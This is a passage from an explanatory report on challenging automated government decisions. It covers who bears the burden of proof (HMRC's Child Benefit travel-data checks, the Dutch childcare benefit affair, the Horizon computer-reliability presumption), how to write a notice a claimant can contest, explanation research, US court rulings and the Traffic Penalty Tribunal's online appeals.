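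At two hours a case, the 400 fresh decisions would take 800 staff hours. Checking all 10,000 stopped payments for 20 minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. The agency would also have to restore the 52 payments it found were wrongly stopped, and it could search those cases for faults in the software.

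## Deciding who has to prove what

How many people appeal depends partly on what they would have to prove. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is missing. The standard of proof determines how convincing that evidence must be. In most disputes over benefits or debts, a fact only has to be more likely than not, while a criminal court has to be sure of guilt. Even where the law puts the burden of proof on the agency, the practical work of finding the documents can fall on the claimant.

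An arrangement that acts first and reviews only on appeal tends to shift all three onto the person affected. In the earlier example, an agency that investigated before stopping the claimant's benefit would need evidence that she had earned the wages on her record. Once the software has stopped the payment, the agency presumes the match is correct, and she has to show that she never worked for the other employer. She has no paperwork from a job she never had, and a company that has never heard of her has little reason to write a letter confirming that. If neither side can prove anything, she loses a benefit she would have kept if the agency had investigated first.

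The agency can also demand stronger evidence than it relied on itself. It acted on a shared name and date of birth, but its reviewer may want months of bank statements from the person affected before restoring her money. If she doesn't reply, the agency takes her silence as agreement, as happened in Robodebt.

### Child Benefit and the missing payroll check

A recent British case shows why it matters what an organisation checks before it asks people for proof. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who normally have to live in the United Kingdom. After a claim for a newborn, HMRC may not hear from the family again until the child turns 16, so it can keep paying people who have moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these people by matching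 its records against airline data held by the Home Office.

The data recorded journeys that people planned, including ones they cancelled. One family never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The Home Office had advised HMRC that the data could justify an enquiry but could not establish where someone lived.

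HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. When the data showed a claimant as absent for 12 weeks or more, experienced staff searched payroll records for signs that the person was still working in the UK before HMRC made contact. This check cleared 527 people. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656, asked them for proof of residence and found 61 per cent of them ineligible.

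When HMRC extended the scheme in August 2025, it dropped the initial payroll check. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available, and it considered the check too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them. In Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026), a Treasury minister says the check was dropped to streamline the process and that employment would be tested in any later enquiry. Claimants therefore had to prove they were employed, which HMRC could have looked up in payroll records.

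By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries, and it suspended each claimant's payments immediately on opening one. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page form with 73 questions. The pilot's form had 14. HMRC also wanted evidence such as travel tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a medical summary, all within a month.

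HMRC says that staff rather than software suspended the payments, so the suspensions may not count as automated decisions. But the procedure was to suspend payments before making enquiries, and staff who followed it gave claimants little protection.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
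| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the first rollout, 59 per cent of claimants turned out to be eligible or were cleared through payroll records. HMRC could have avoided suspending most of the 5,327 cleared through payroll records by checking those records first, although the check it eventually used was simpler than the pilot's and more generous to claimants. The results were worst in Northern Ireland, where people often fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, leaving no record of their return. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told MPs on the Treasury Committee that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible.

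The lower proportion of ineligible claimants in the rollout has other possible causes. The Home Office had searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. After complaints increased in October, HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. HMRC thinks this explains the difference from the pilot, and the National Audit Office thinks the telephone option probably lowered the threshold of evidence.

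Some of the people who cleared themselves by telephone may therefore have been living abroad, but nobody knows how many. The lower standard helped honest parents who couldn't get a doctor's letter, but also anyone prepared to lie. HMRC could have measured how often callers lied by asking a random sample of them for documents afterwards, while continuing to pay them.

### What a missing reply proves

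HMRC's procedure was to end payments to claimants who did not respond. In January 2026, Marks told MPs that 5,600 cases remained open because the claimants had not answered letters, calls or other contacts, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). HMRC later corrected its December count of open cases to 10,000, so the number of claimants who had not responded may have been higher.

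According to the monthly figures in the letter from Marks, findings of ineligibility rose from 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February, while the number of people confirmed eligible rose only from 12,800 to 13,700. About nine in ten of the cases HMRC closed in those two months therefore went against the claimant, as one would expect if HMRC was mostly closing the files of people who had not replied. However, the totals do not separate claimants whom HMRC showed to be living abroad from those who did not reply.

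Silence is some evidence that a person has left. An emigrant may never see the letter, and has no reason to answer it honestly. But people still living in the UK also fail to reply because they have moved house, are in hospital or can't face the form. The share of silent claimants who are eligible is:

eligible share = eligible people who do not reply ÷ everyone who does not reply

Suppose HMRC matches 1,000 claimants, of whom 600 live in the UK and 400 have emigrated. If 15 per cent of the residents and 60 per cent of the emigrants fail to reply, the silent claimants are 240 emigrants and 90 residents who are still eligible. Each of these 330 people is more likely than not to have emigrated, so HMRC could end all their claims and meet the usual civil standard each time, but 27 per cent of those decisions would be wrong.

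These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of earlier checks. If a payroll search first clears half of the residents, only 45 silent residents remain and the eligible share falls to 16 per cent. If a follow-up call then gets a reply from a third of those, the share falls to 11 per cent. A missing reply is better evidence once an organisation has cleared the people it could on its own and tried to contact the rest in more than one way.

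The Detail reports that claimants overturned about 14 per cent of the HMRC pilot's findings of ineligibility on appeal. In the rollout, the number found ineligible fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in late July, when some requests for reconsideration were still outstanding. These corrections cover only people who challenged the result, and someone who could not answer the first letter may not manage an appeal either.

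HMRC redesigned the procedure for a second rollout in March 2026. It restored the initial payroll check and added others, including checks to exclude Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland and claims for children born after the absence. The Home Office added ferry and rail journeys to the data. Claimants now have at least a month to reply, and payments continue during that time. If they don't reply, HMRC suspends the payments and allows another month before deciding whether to end them. The first form has 15 questions, and claimants can use it to explain that they did not travel as planned. In the early months, staff also made follow-up calls and sent texts.

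By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claimants ineligible. It is too early to tell whether this is an improvement on the first rollout's 39 per cent, as Marks claims, because the cases that close first can be unrepresentative. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8 per cent in December to 41 per cent in February.

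Under the new sequence, failing to reply has gradually greater consequences, which is reasonable. The weak point is the final step, where HMRC can still stop someone's benefit with no evidence beyond the travel data and two unanswered letters. It would be safer to require a second sign that the family has gone, such as a school's confirmation that the child has left, or at least evidence that the letters reached the right address.

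Failure to reply is weaker evidence that someone owes an old debt than that they are no longer entitled to a current payment. A parent who relies on Child Benefit will usually get in touch when it stops. A person who stopped claiming four years ago may have moved since, or may not open a letter from an agency they no longer deal with. An organisation should therefore not decide that someone owes a debt only because they did not reply.

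### When a small gap costs the whole benefit

Rules of proof also determine how much people lose when their evidence is incomplete. The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and later required some parents to prove what they had spent. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves, and for much of the 2010s, those who could not prove they had paid their full share could lose the entire year's benefit, even if only a few hundred euros were in doubt. Officials also reclaimed money over errors such as a missing signature. This affected tens of thousands of families, many of whom fell deep into debt.

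Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000 and the benefit covered 90 per cent, so the family received €9,000 and had to contribute €1,000. It can prove payments of only €9,500. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it repays the full €9,000. Under a proportionate rule, it keeps 90 per cent of the €9,500, or €8,550, and repays €450. The same missing receipts cost the family twenty times as much under the all-or-nothing rule.

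Parents could appeal, but for years this did not help them much. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed a proportionate reduction. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

From 2013 the tax authority also used a risk-scoring model to select some applications for checks by officials. The model helped determine which families had to prove their costs under a rule that few could satisfy completely, though it did not calculate the debts. Checking that each calculation followed the rule would not have protected these families. An organisation designing an appeal system should therefore limit the loss to the part of the claim that a missing document concerns.

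### The presumption that computers work

In English criminal trials, the court presumes that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it must prove that it was working. A defendant who cannot show this has to contest the output on the assumption that the computer was working properly.

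This presumption helped convict hundreds of sub-postmasters, the people who ran local post offices. The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, sometimes reported that money was missing from a branch when it was not. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up these shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. The sub-postmasters knew they had not taken the money but could not see inside the system to find out why the figures were wrong. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system.

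These were criminal trials, so the prosecution had to meet the highest standard of proof. That standard gave the sub-postmasters little protection because the court could presume from the computer's figures that money was missing, which was the fact in dispute. Raising the standard of proof for an adverse decision will similarly achieve little if reviewers treat the software's output as true.

The opposite rule applied until 2000. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had been operating properly before a court could admit a document it produced. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* notes that this became difficult as the volume of computer evidence grew. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repeal, and the presumption of reliability replaced section 69. The Ministry of Justice points out that reviving section 69 today could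 require prosecutors to prove the reliability of every phone that sent a text message. It suggests limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding messages and photographs that a device merely records.

The ministry asked for views on the presumption in January 2025, and in September 2026 it was still promising on its page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an attempt to abolish the presumption in March 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed that courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords that France, Germany and India had stricter rules and that their criminal courts were still functioning. He had the impression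 that the government preferred to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

The presumption appears to remain in force. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026) mainly concerns matters such as summonses, warrants and sentencing, and most of its changes took effect on 5 October. Even a new rule would have to deal with how someone can contest a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it, a question Baroness Kidron raised in the March debate, according to Parallel Parliament.

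Disclosure is an alternative to changing the burden of proof. A defendant who receives a system's error records may be able to show that it was faulty even if the presumption remains. But disclosure depends on the organisation looking for faults and admitting them, and requiring it to prove that its software is reliable gives it a reason to look for them.

### The case for asking claimants

Fraud investigators have good reasons to ask claimants for evidence. A family knows where it lives and can often prove it more easily than HMRC can prove otherwise. HMRC estimates that it lost £270 million to fraud and error in Child Benefit in 2024–25, or 2 per cent of spending, and that the first rollout saved £60 million. It also considered asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility periodically, but concluded that enquiries affecting less than 1 per cent of claimants would be less of a burden.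 If claimants had no duty to answer, people who had moved abroad could keep the money by saying nothing.

None of this requires HMRC to suspend payments before asking, or to ask for information it already has. Waiting a month before suspending payments would cost about £1.1 million at 2026–27 rates if all 9,300 ineligible claimants had one child each, and £1.8 million if they each had two. The higher figure is about 3 per cent of the estimated saving, and HMRC could try to recover the money.

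The payroll check probably helped fraud control as well. HMRC found that 61 per cent of the claimants it contacted in the pilot were ineligible, compared with 38 per cent in the first rollout. The longer period of travel and the telephone confirmations explain part of that difference. But each enquiry into a parent whose job was already on HMRC's records took staff time that could have been spent finding someone who really had left, and HMRC also had to handle more than 22,500 calls from claimants.

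### Ways to divide the burden

An organisation can require itself to prove the facts before it acts. This is the fairest rule for debts and for ending a benefit someone already receives, because the organisation is the one seeking the change and usually has better means of investigating. For example, an agency may be able to compel an employer to hand over pay records that a claimant could only ask for. But the rule is expensive, and an agency that investigated every case this way would bring back routine human review. The rule also suits first applications less well, because the applicant knows most of the relevant facts.

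Searching the data an organisation already holds costs much less. Software can do much of the searching, so this option keeps most of the savings of an appeal-only design. British law supports dividing the work between the claimant and the organisation. In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), the House of Lords described benefit decisions as a cooperative investigation in which claimants supply what they know and the department finds out what it is better placed to discover. But a search that finds nothing should not count against anyone, because payroll records do not cover self-employed people or parents living on benefits. The Detail reports that these groups make up most cases.

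The burden can also move back and forth as each side produces specific evidence. HMRC would have to tell a parent the date and details of the flight it relied on, and the parent would then have to answer. If she sent the airline's refund notice to show that she had cancelled the trip, HMRC would have to show that she had left anyway. This keeps the enquiry short because both sides argue about one fact instead of working through 73 questions.

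Facts from people's own lives, such as "I have never worked for this company", should count as specific evidence and shift the burden of proof to the organisation. If an agency demanded proof of a software fault, it would repeat the problem with Horizon. Once the burden shifts, how much the organisation must prove can vary with the software. An agency could defend a simple subtraction by showing the calculation, but would need test results to defend a risk score.

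An organisation should require less proof of older events, because people lose documents, employers close and banks delete statements, and because the organisation usually chose when to start the enquiry. It could accept a signed statement about events from several years ago unless it has specific evidence against it, and it should not ask for documents older than those it told people to keep. Dishonest claimants might then benefit from waiting, but the organisation can reduce that risk by making enquiries sooner, and it can still rely on its own old records if they are good enough. This may soon matter again for Child Benefit, because Marks says that HMRC and the Home Office are considering a longer search period to protect the scheme's savings. If they adopt it, HMRC will ask more parents to account for journeys they can no longer document.

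## Writing a notice that a person can use to contest the decision

A claimant can object that she never worked for a company only if she knows that the agency counted wages from that company. She has to learn this from the notice, which is the letter or message announcing the decision. In the earlier worked example, 30 per cent of wronged people did not understand the notice, and no improvement at later stages could help them.

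A usable notice contains:

1. a statement that software made the decision, and whether anyone checked it
2. the outcome and its practical effect
3. the rule the organisation applied
4. the person's own data, and where each item came from
5. the step at which those data changed the result
6. the evidence that would lead to a different result
7. how to challenge the decision
8. the deadline
9. what happens in the meantime

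The fourth and fifth items matter most for finding a mistake, because the person can compare them with what she knows about her own life. The ICO's draft guidance also requires information about the particular decision, so repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. For a refused loan, the ICO suggests telling the applicant which data the lender used, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified.

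### Two letters about the same cut

Suppose the other woman's wages were too low to stop the claimant's benefit and only reduced it. The full rate is £750 a month. She can earn £200 without losing anything, and each pound above that costs her 50p. Her real earnings of £500 entitle her to £600. The false match adds £400 in wages, which cuts her payment to £400. The agency might write:

> We have reviewed your award under regulation 14 and worked out a new amount. From 28 April you will receive £400 a month. We based this on the information we hold about your circumstances. If you disagree, you can ask us to look at the decision again. You can find out how we use your data on our website.

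Every sentence is easy to read, but the claimant cannot tell that the cut has anything to do with wages. She may assume that the government has lowered the rates. If she does ask for a review, she has nothing specific to say. A better letter would be:

> 10 April
>
> Your monthly payment will fall from £600 to £400 on 28 April. Our software made this decision, and no member of staff has checked it.
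>
> Your payment is falling because the tax authority has told us that in March you earned £500 from Harbour Café and £400 from Northgate Cleaning. We had no record of Northgate before. Our software treated the Northgate wages as yours because the name and date of birth matched.
>
> You can earn £200 a month before your payment falls. We take off 50p for every £1 you earn above that (regulation 14). Your recorded earnings of £900 reduce the full rate of £750 by £350. Without the Northgate wages, we would pay you £600.
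>
> If you have never worked for Northgate, tell us and we will check with the company. You do not need to prove it. If you did work there but the amount or month is wrong, send us a payslip or bank statement, or tell us why you can't.
>
> Phone us, reply online or return the enclosed slip by 10 May. A member of staff with power to change the decision will answer within 14 days. If you contact us by 27 April, we will keep paying £600 until we answer. If we then find that your payment should have been £400, you may have to repay the difference.

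The second letter has fewer than 250 words. An agency may not like admitting that it matched the wages on a name and date of birth alone, but this detail shows the claimant how the mistake could have happened. Software can produce the second paragraph by comparing this month's record with last month's and reporting what changed. A first application has no earlier record, so the agency would have to list the entries that affected the result most, starting with those the applicant did not supply.

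### Explanation, recourse and contestation

Huang and Grote distinguish two purposes that an explanation of a decision can serve. One is recourse, the ability to get a better decision next time. The other is contestability, which they define as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a past decision be revoked. (This is narrower than the sense used so far, which also covers the procedure for challenging and reversing a decision.) Someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision as correct, while someone who contests it believes it may be wrong.

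Researchers often recommend counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in a person's data that would have changed the result. These are easy to produce and understand, but they may help with recourse and still be useless for contesting the decision.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60 points. An applicant scores 57. Each extra £1,000 of income would add one point, and a past default on her record takes off 15. The bank tells her that it would have approved the loan if she earned £3,000 more. This is true, and she could work longer hours and apply again. But the default belongs to someone else, and without it she would have scored 72. Software that searches for the smallest change that would get her approved reports the income and leaves out the default, so she may spend a year earning more money to make up for the bank's mistake.

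A different counterfactual can support a challenge. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who applied for low-skilled service jobs and was rejected after personality tests. It would have helped him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have had to connect his result to his bipolar disorder and show, using the reports he had from earlier jobs, that the disorder did not affect his work. Another applicant with the same test result might have no such reports, so no single explanation will help everybody.

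Huang and Grote also separate the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. They require only a serious possibility of error to start a review. This is a sensible standard for notices because the claimant cannot investigate the wage match herself and needs only enough information to make the agency investigate it.

### What an explanation can prove

Freiesleben and colleagues define mathematically the two errors described earlier, misjudging the person and misapplying the lender's standard. In their account of lending, *y* is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. Her true characteristics are *x*, and *p(x)* is the true probability that someone with those characteristics repays. The lender approves applicants whose probability of repaying exceeds a threshold, τ. But it has only a model's estimate of that probability, *p̂*, and the data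 in its files, *x̃*, and either may be wrong.

| Decision | When the lender approves |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | *y* = 1 |
| Epistemically correct | *p(x)* > τ |
| Actual | *p̂(x̃)* > τ |

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the first row and epistemically contestable if it differs from the second. The researchers prove that common explanation methods, even combined with sound intuitions about how decisions should work, do not establish either kind of contestability. The methods show only that the model makes a mistake somewhere among cases similar to the applicant's.

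Suppose the bank refuses someone who earns £29,900, and its software would have approved her at £30,000. If applicants this similar should get the same answer, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval at £30,000, in which case the refusal stands. The same limit applies to Anchors, a method that finds conditions sufficient to produce the model's decision. LIME, which estimates how each piece of data raises or lowers the result in similar cases, provides even weaker evidence, because it can show that the model's probabilities are inaccurate but not that any decision is wrong.

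A false entry that changed the result is stronger evidence of error than disagreement between equally good models, which gives only a probability of error. If 70 out of 100 equally good models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her, a model picked at random from the set has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her, provided her data are correct. That justifies a review, even though the refusal may be right.

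Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that people should see their data, learn how much equally good models disagree about their case, and be able to add evidence and try out corrected values. Their argument assumes that lender and applicant both want an accurate decision. They leave open who should provide the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict, as they often do over debts and benefits.

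Court records give some support to the view that an explanation alone is not enough. Stewart also classified the explanations people had received in the resolved cases from the survey described earlier. Challengers who obtained evidence about the system won about 94 per cent of the time, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no such evidence lost. Four cases is a very small sample, Stewart did the coding alone, and the earlier caveat about which cases reach court also applies.

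### Letting people test the decision

Stewart proposes a right to "counterfactual interrogation". Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask to submit altered versions of their own data and see how the result changes. The organisation would have to run the tests on the version of the model that made the decision, and could limit each person to 50 queries. The person would decide what to test, whereas the organisation chooses which counterfactual explanation to give.

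In Stewart's example, hiring software gives a 58-year-old called Maria a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and her score rises to 0.71. The higher score gives her grounds for an appeal in which the employer must justify the difference, but it does not automatically reverse the rejection.

Huang and Grote recommend a similar arrangement, partly because an organisation that selects the explanations can leave out the damaging ones. They also note that a thorough search may need many tests. A model might reject a woman who is not white and still reject her if she changes only her sex or only her race, but accept her if she changes both. Five characteristics already give 31 combinations to check. Because people may not know which facts are worth testing, Huang and Grote suggest giving them a caseworker, which makes the option much more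 expensive.

Organisations could also cheat by making the software behave better during tests than in real decisions, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart proposes unannounced audits and a log of any differences between the two modes.

Neither paper includes a trial of these proposals. Testing would add little to the second letter above, because the agency has already told the claimant what she would receive without the Northgate wages. It would be more useful to people whom software has scored or ranked, because they have no published formula to check.

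### What courts require

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its judgment in case C-203/22, explains that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that sending the customer the algorithm is not enough. She must be able to understand which of her data the organisation used and how, so that she can challenge the decision.

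The court suggested that an organisation could tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The bank in the loan example could try to satisfy this by mentioning the £3,000 of income and leaving out the default. An organisation that wants to meet the ruling's purpose should also disclose the data that counted against the person. The case concerned the right of access, which people exercise by making a request. Including the same information in the first letter spares them that request while the appeal deadline is running.

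French law goes further by penalizing a missing disclosure. A public body that bases a decision about an individual on an algorithm must say so in the decision. On request, it must also disclose the data it used, their sources, and the parameters and their weights. Since July 2020, Article 47 of the French data protection act has made a fully automated administrative decision void if the statement that an algorithm was used is missing. The penalty applies only to that statement, so a claimant whose letter mentioned an algorithm but not Northgate could not have the decision annulled under this rule. She would have to request the details before she could find the mistake.

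American courts have addressed the content of notices under the Constitution's due process guarantee, which requires fair procedure before a state takes away someone's property, including benefits. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the federal district court in Idaho considered software that set annual care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted money for each recorded need. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 for her age and gained $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other adjustments.

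Idaho's first notice, which the same court had quoted in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* (2012), listed the person's eligibility and several regulations, with a general statement that the department used a needs assessment to calculate budgets. Although the department attached the assessment and the full calculation, the court found the notice inadequate because recipients could not tell why their budgets had fallen since the year before. In 2015 the federal appeals court for the region agreed, holding that people need enough detail to prepare a response.

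The court rejected a second version for the same fault, and in 2016 it rejected a third because of a box that assessors could tick to confirm they had "observed or verified" a change in someone's abilities. An assessor who had relied on another person's comments could tick it without explaining anything, which would leave the recipient unable to dispute those comments. The court suggested using separate boxes and requiring assessors to explain anything they had verified but not observed.

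As well as ruling on the notice, the court held that the software itself violated due process because it was unreliable. Its developers had discarded about two-thirds of their original records because of errors and gaps, and the department expected the budget to be too low for up to 15 per cent of participants. Staff had once reconsidered budgets on request and raised 62 per cent of those they reviewed, but the department had abolished that step.

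The remaining appeal depended on whether someone needed more money for "health and safety", a phrase the department had never defined. People who lost the first review received no reasons. One service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. The court ordered the department to write a standard, improve and test the software, and make sure each participant had a competent person to help them before it confirmed a cut.

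The Arkansas ruling was narrower. In 2016 the state began using a computerised assessment to set hours of home care, and it cut 90-year-old Ethel Jacobs's care to 35 hours a week. After a trial that October, a federal judge found that the state had not adequately explained the cut in writing, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. A hearing officer had already reversed another recipient's cut for the same reason. The judgment in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* gave Jacobs a permanent injunction on her claim about notice but rejected her claim that the state lacked clear standards. It therefore required the state to explain its formula but not to replace it.

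That may have been difficult. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the plaintiffs, reports in *ARChoices* that the responsible director and senior staff testified that they did not understand the 16-page algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

A separate case in the Arkansas state courts concerned notice to the public. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order for recipients who said the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information* acknowledges that in May 2018 a court barred the state from using the method until it had adopted the rule properly, because its public announcement had not described the change. The 2018 ruling concerns how an agency makes rules, so it does not establish what an individual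 letter must contain.

Winning in court has not reliably produced good notices. Arkansas revised its letters after the 2016 ruling, but a later lawsuit alleged that the new letters also failed to explain cuts, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a case about improper cuts and to change its practices (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023). The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, written by the plaintiffs' side, reports that Idaho had still not introduced a fair system when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

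People may also find it harder to bring such cases, so an agency should not rely on lawsuits to learn that its letters are unusable. In August 2025 a federal appeals court dismissed a Nebraska woman's claim that the state had given her inadequate notice when it ended her Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim* explains that the court saw no continuing violation of the law, so it held that the state's constitutional immunity blocked the relief she wanted. In *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2026), she petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether such a claim alleges a continuing violation.

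### Trade secrets, gaming and length

Companies often object that a full explanation would expose trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that a company must give the allegedly secret information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot bar access to trade secrets as a general rule. France's Constitutional Council took a stricter line in 2018, ruling that an authority may not base a decision on an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. Lawfare recommends settling the matter earlier, through government contracts that forbid suppliers from using secrecy to obstruct challenges.

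Idaho's dispute shows that a person may need only a small part of an assessment booklet to challenge a decision. The department would not allow people to use the copyrighted booklet at their hearings, although a few points on the assessment could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would learn to give the right answers. The court decided that the risk of uncorrected errors mattered more. It proposed disclosing only the scoring pages and worksheets, under an order restricting their further use.

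The risk of gaming is a weaker reason to withhold records of past events. Knowing that the agency counted £400 from Northgate does not help a claimant change what Northgate paid. The risk is greater when people can adjust what they report to improve a score, and Huang and Grote warn that people who are already well off are best able to do this. For fraud detection, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run tests. An agency could similarly keep the signals that triggered an enquiry confidential but disclose every fact it used to cut someone's benefit.

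A letter that covers all nine items could become too long to read, so an agency can put the disputed fact, the effect and the deadline on the first page and make the full calculation available to anyone who wants it. The Court of Justice has not asked for every step of the calculation, and in Idaho both sides agreed that the notice did not have to include the supporting evidence. The agency should also send a copy of the notice to the person's guardian or helper if they have one.

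### Testing whether a better notice works

The case for clearer notices rests mainly on legal principle and common sense. None of the rulings or papers discussed here measures whether clearer notices increase appeals or make them more accurate. The ICO expects clear explanations to reduce unnecessary challenges, but its guidance contains no test of this. Stewart's comparison covers only people who had already brought a legal challenge, so it cannot show whether a better letter would have led others to appeal.

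An agency could test whether a new letter leads more people to appeal wrong decisions by sending the old and new letters to people at random. Both groups would have about the same share of wrong decisions, so the agency could compare how often wronged people appealed without knowing who they were. It would only have to count well-founded appeals per 1,000 letters, as judged by reviewers who did not know which letter each person had received.

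In the earlier worked example, 10.5 people in every 1,000 brought a well-founded appeal, and the figure would rise to 15 if everyone understood the notice. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size, the agency would need to send about 10,000 of each letter. It should also count unfounded appeals, because a good notice may persuade people that a correct decision is correct.

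## Making a challenge cheap to bring and possible to answer

A good notice tells the claimant which wages to dispute, but she still has to appeal. The low appeal rate was the main limit on corrections in the earlier worked example. An agency can raise that rate by making it easier to appeal, but it then has to answer everyone who does, and AI tools that write an appeal in seconds are making that harder.

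### An online tribunal for traffic penalties

The Traffic Penalty Tribunal decides motorists' appeals against penalties issued by more than 300 local authorities in Wales and in England outside London. The penalties are for parking violations, driving in bus lanes, entering clean air zones without paying and similar offences, and cameras supply the evidence for many of them.

A motorist first has to object to the authority. If it rejects the objection, its letter gives her a PIN code linked to the penalty. According to *Dispute resolution through the Fast Online Appeals Management (FOAM) system* (Sheppard and Duckworth, 2021), she then enters the code on the tribunal's website, explains what went wrong and uploads any photographs or documents. The system notifies the authority, which uploads its own evidence. Each side can see and comment on the other's evidence, and the adjudicator can send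 questions to both. An authority that does not want to defend the penalty presses a "no contest" button, and the motorist hears that she has won, usually on the day she appealed. Otherwise an adjudicator decides and gives short written reasons. Sheppard was the chief adjudicator at the time, so this is the tribunal's own account of its system.

The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) records that the tribunal received 27,825 cases in the year and had 21 part-time adjudicators and a chief adjudicator. Appealing is free, and an adjudicator can order a motorist to pay the authority's costs only for frivolous, vexatious or wholly unreasonable conduct. Nearly 95 per cent of appellants do everything online. Adjudicators decided 13,232 cases on the documents and held 3,297 hearings by telephone or video. A chart in the report shows that the tribunal closed 34 per cent of cases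 within 14 days and 72 per cent within 28, though the introduction gives a higher 14-day figure. In 2021 the tribunal closed more than half within 14 days.

Motorists won 7,152 appeals and lost 10,029. The authorities did not contest 4,831 of the wins, or about two-thirds. When an authority did contest the case and the motorist did not withdraw, the motorist won 19 per cent of the time. Most of the authorities that did not contest an appeal had recently rejected the same motorist's objection. The tribunal explains that some motorists produce new evidence on appeal, such as proof that they had sold the car. Some authorities may also look at a case properly only when they have to prepare a defence. The share of uncontested wins was highest at the Dartford river crossing, at 450 of 467. Motorists with equally good cases who gave up after the first rejection had to pay the penalty.

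The tribunal is cheap partly because adjudicators only find the facts and apply the rules. They cannot cancel a penalty out of sympathy or reduce the amount, though they can invite the authority to do so. Sheppard and Duckworth report a trial with some social security cases, in which the tribunal replaced number plates with dummy National Insurance numbers and "bus lane" with "disability living allowance". They thought the trial worked well enough to show that the system could be adapted. It tested the software but not whether disabled claimants could use it.

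### Designing the path for a benefits agency

One contact with the agency should be enough to bring a challenge. If the claimant phones to say she has never worked for Northgate, the agency can record that statement as her challenge. A form would ask for her name, reference number and decision date, which the agency already has. The telephone confirmations in the Child Benefit scheme may have lowered the standard of evidence, but an agency can avoid this by not deciding a challenge on the call alone.

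Some people need to speak to someone to make an appeal. Tribunal staff help motorists through the online form or complete it for them, and front-desk staff at an agency with local offices could do the same. Only 5.6 per cent of appeals arrive by post or email, but this does not show that a website is enough, because the figure leaves out people who found the website too difficult and paid the penalty instead. Internet access is also likely to be less common among benefit claimants than among motorists.

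The PIN is a simple way to prefill a case. It connects the appeal to the penalty, so the motorist does not have to describe the decision she is disputing. A benefits agency could go further and show the claimant each employer on her record, with a button beside it marked "This isn't mine".

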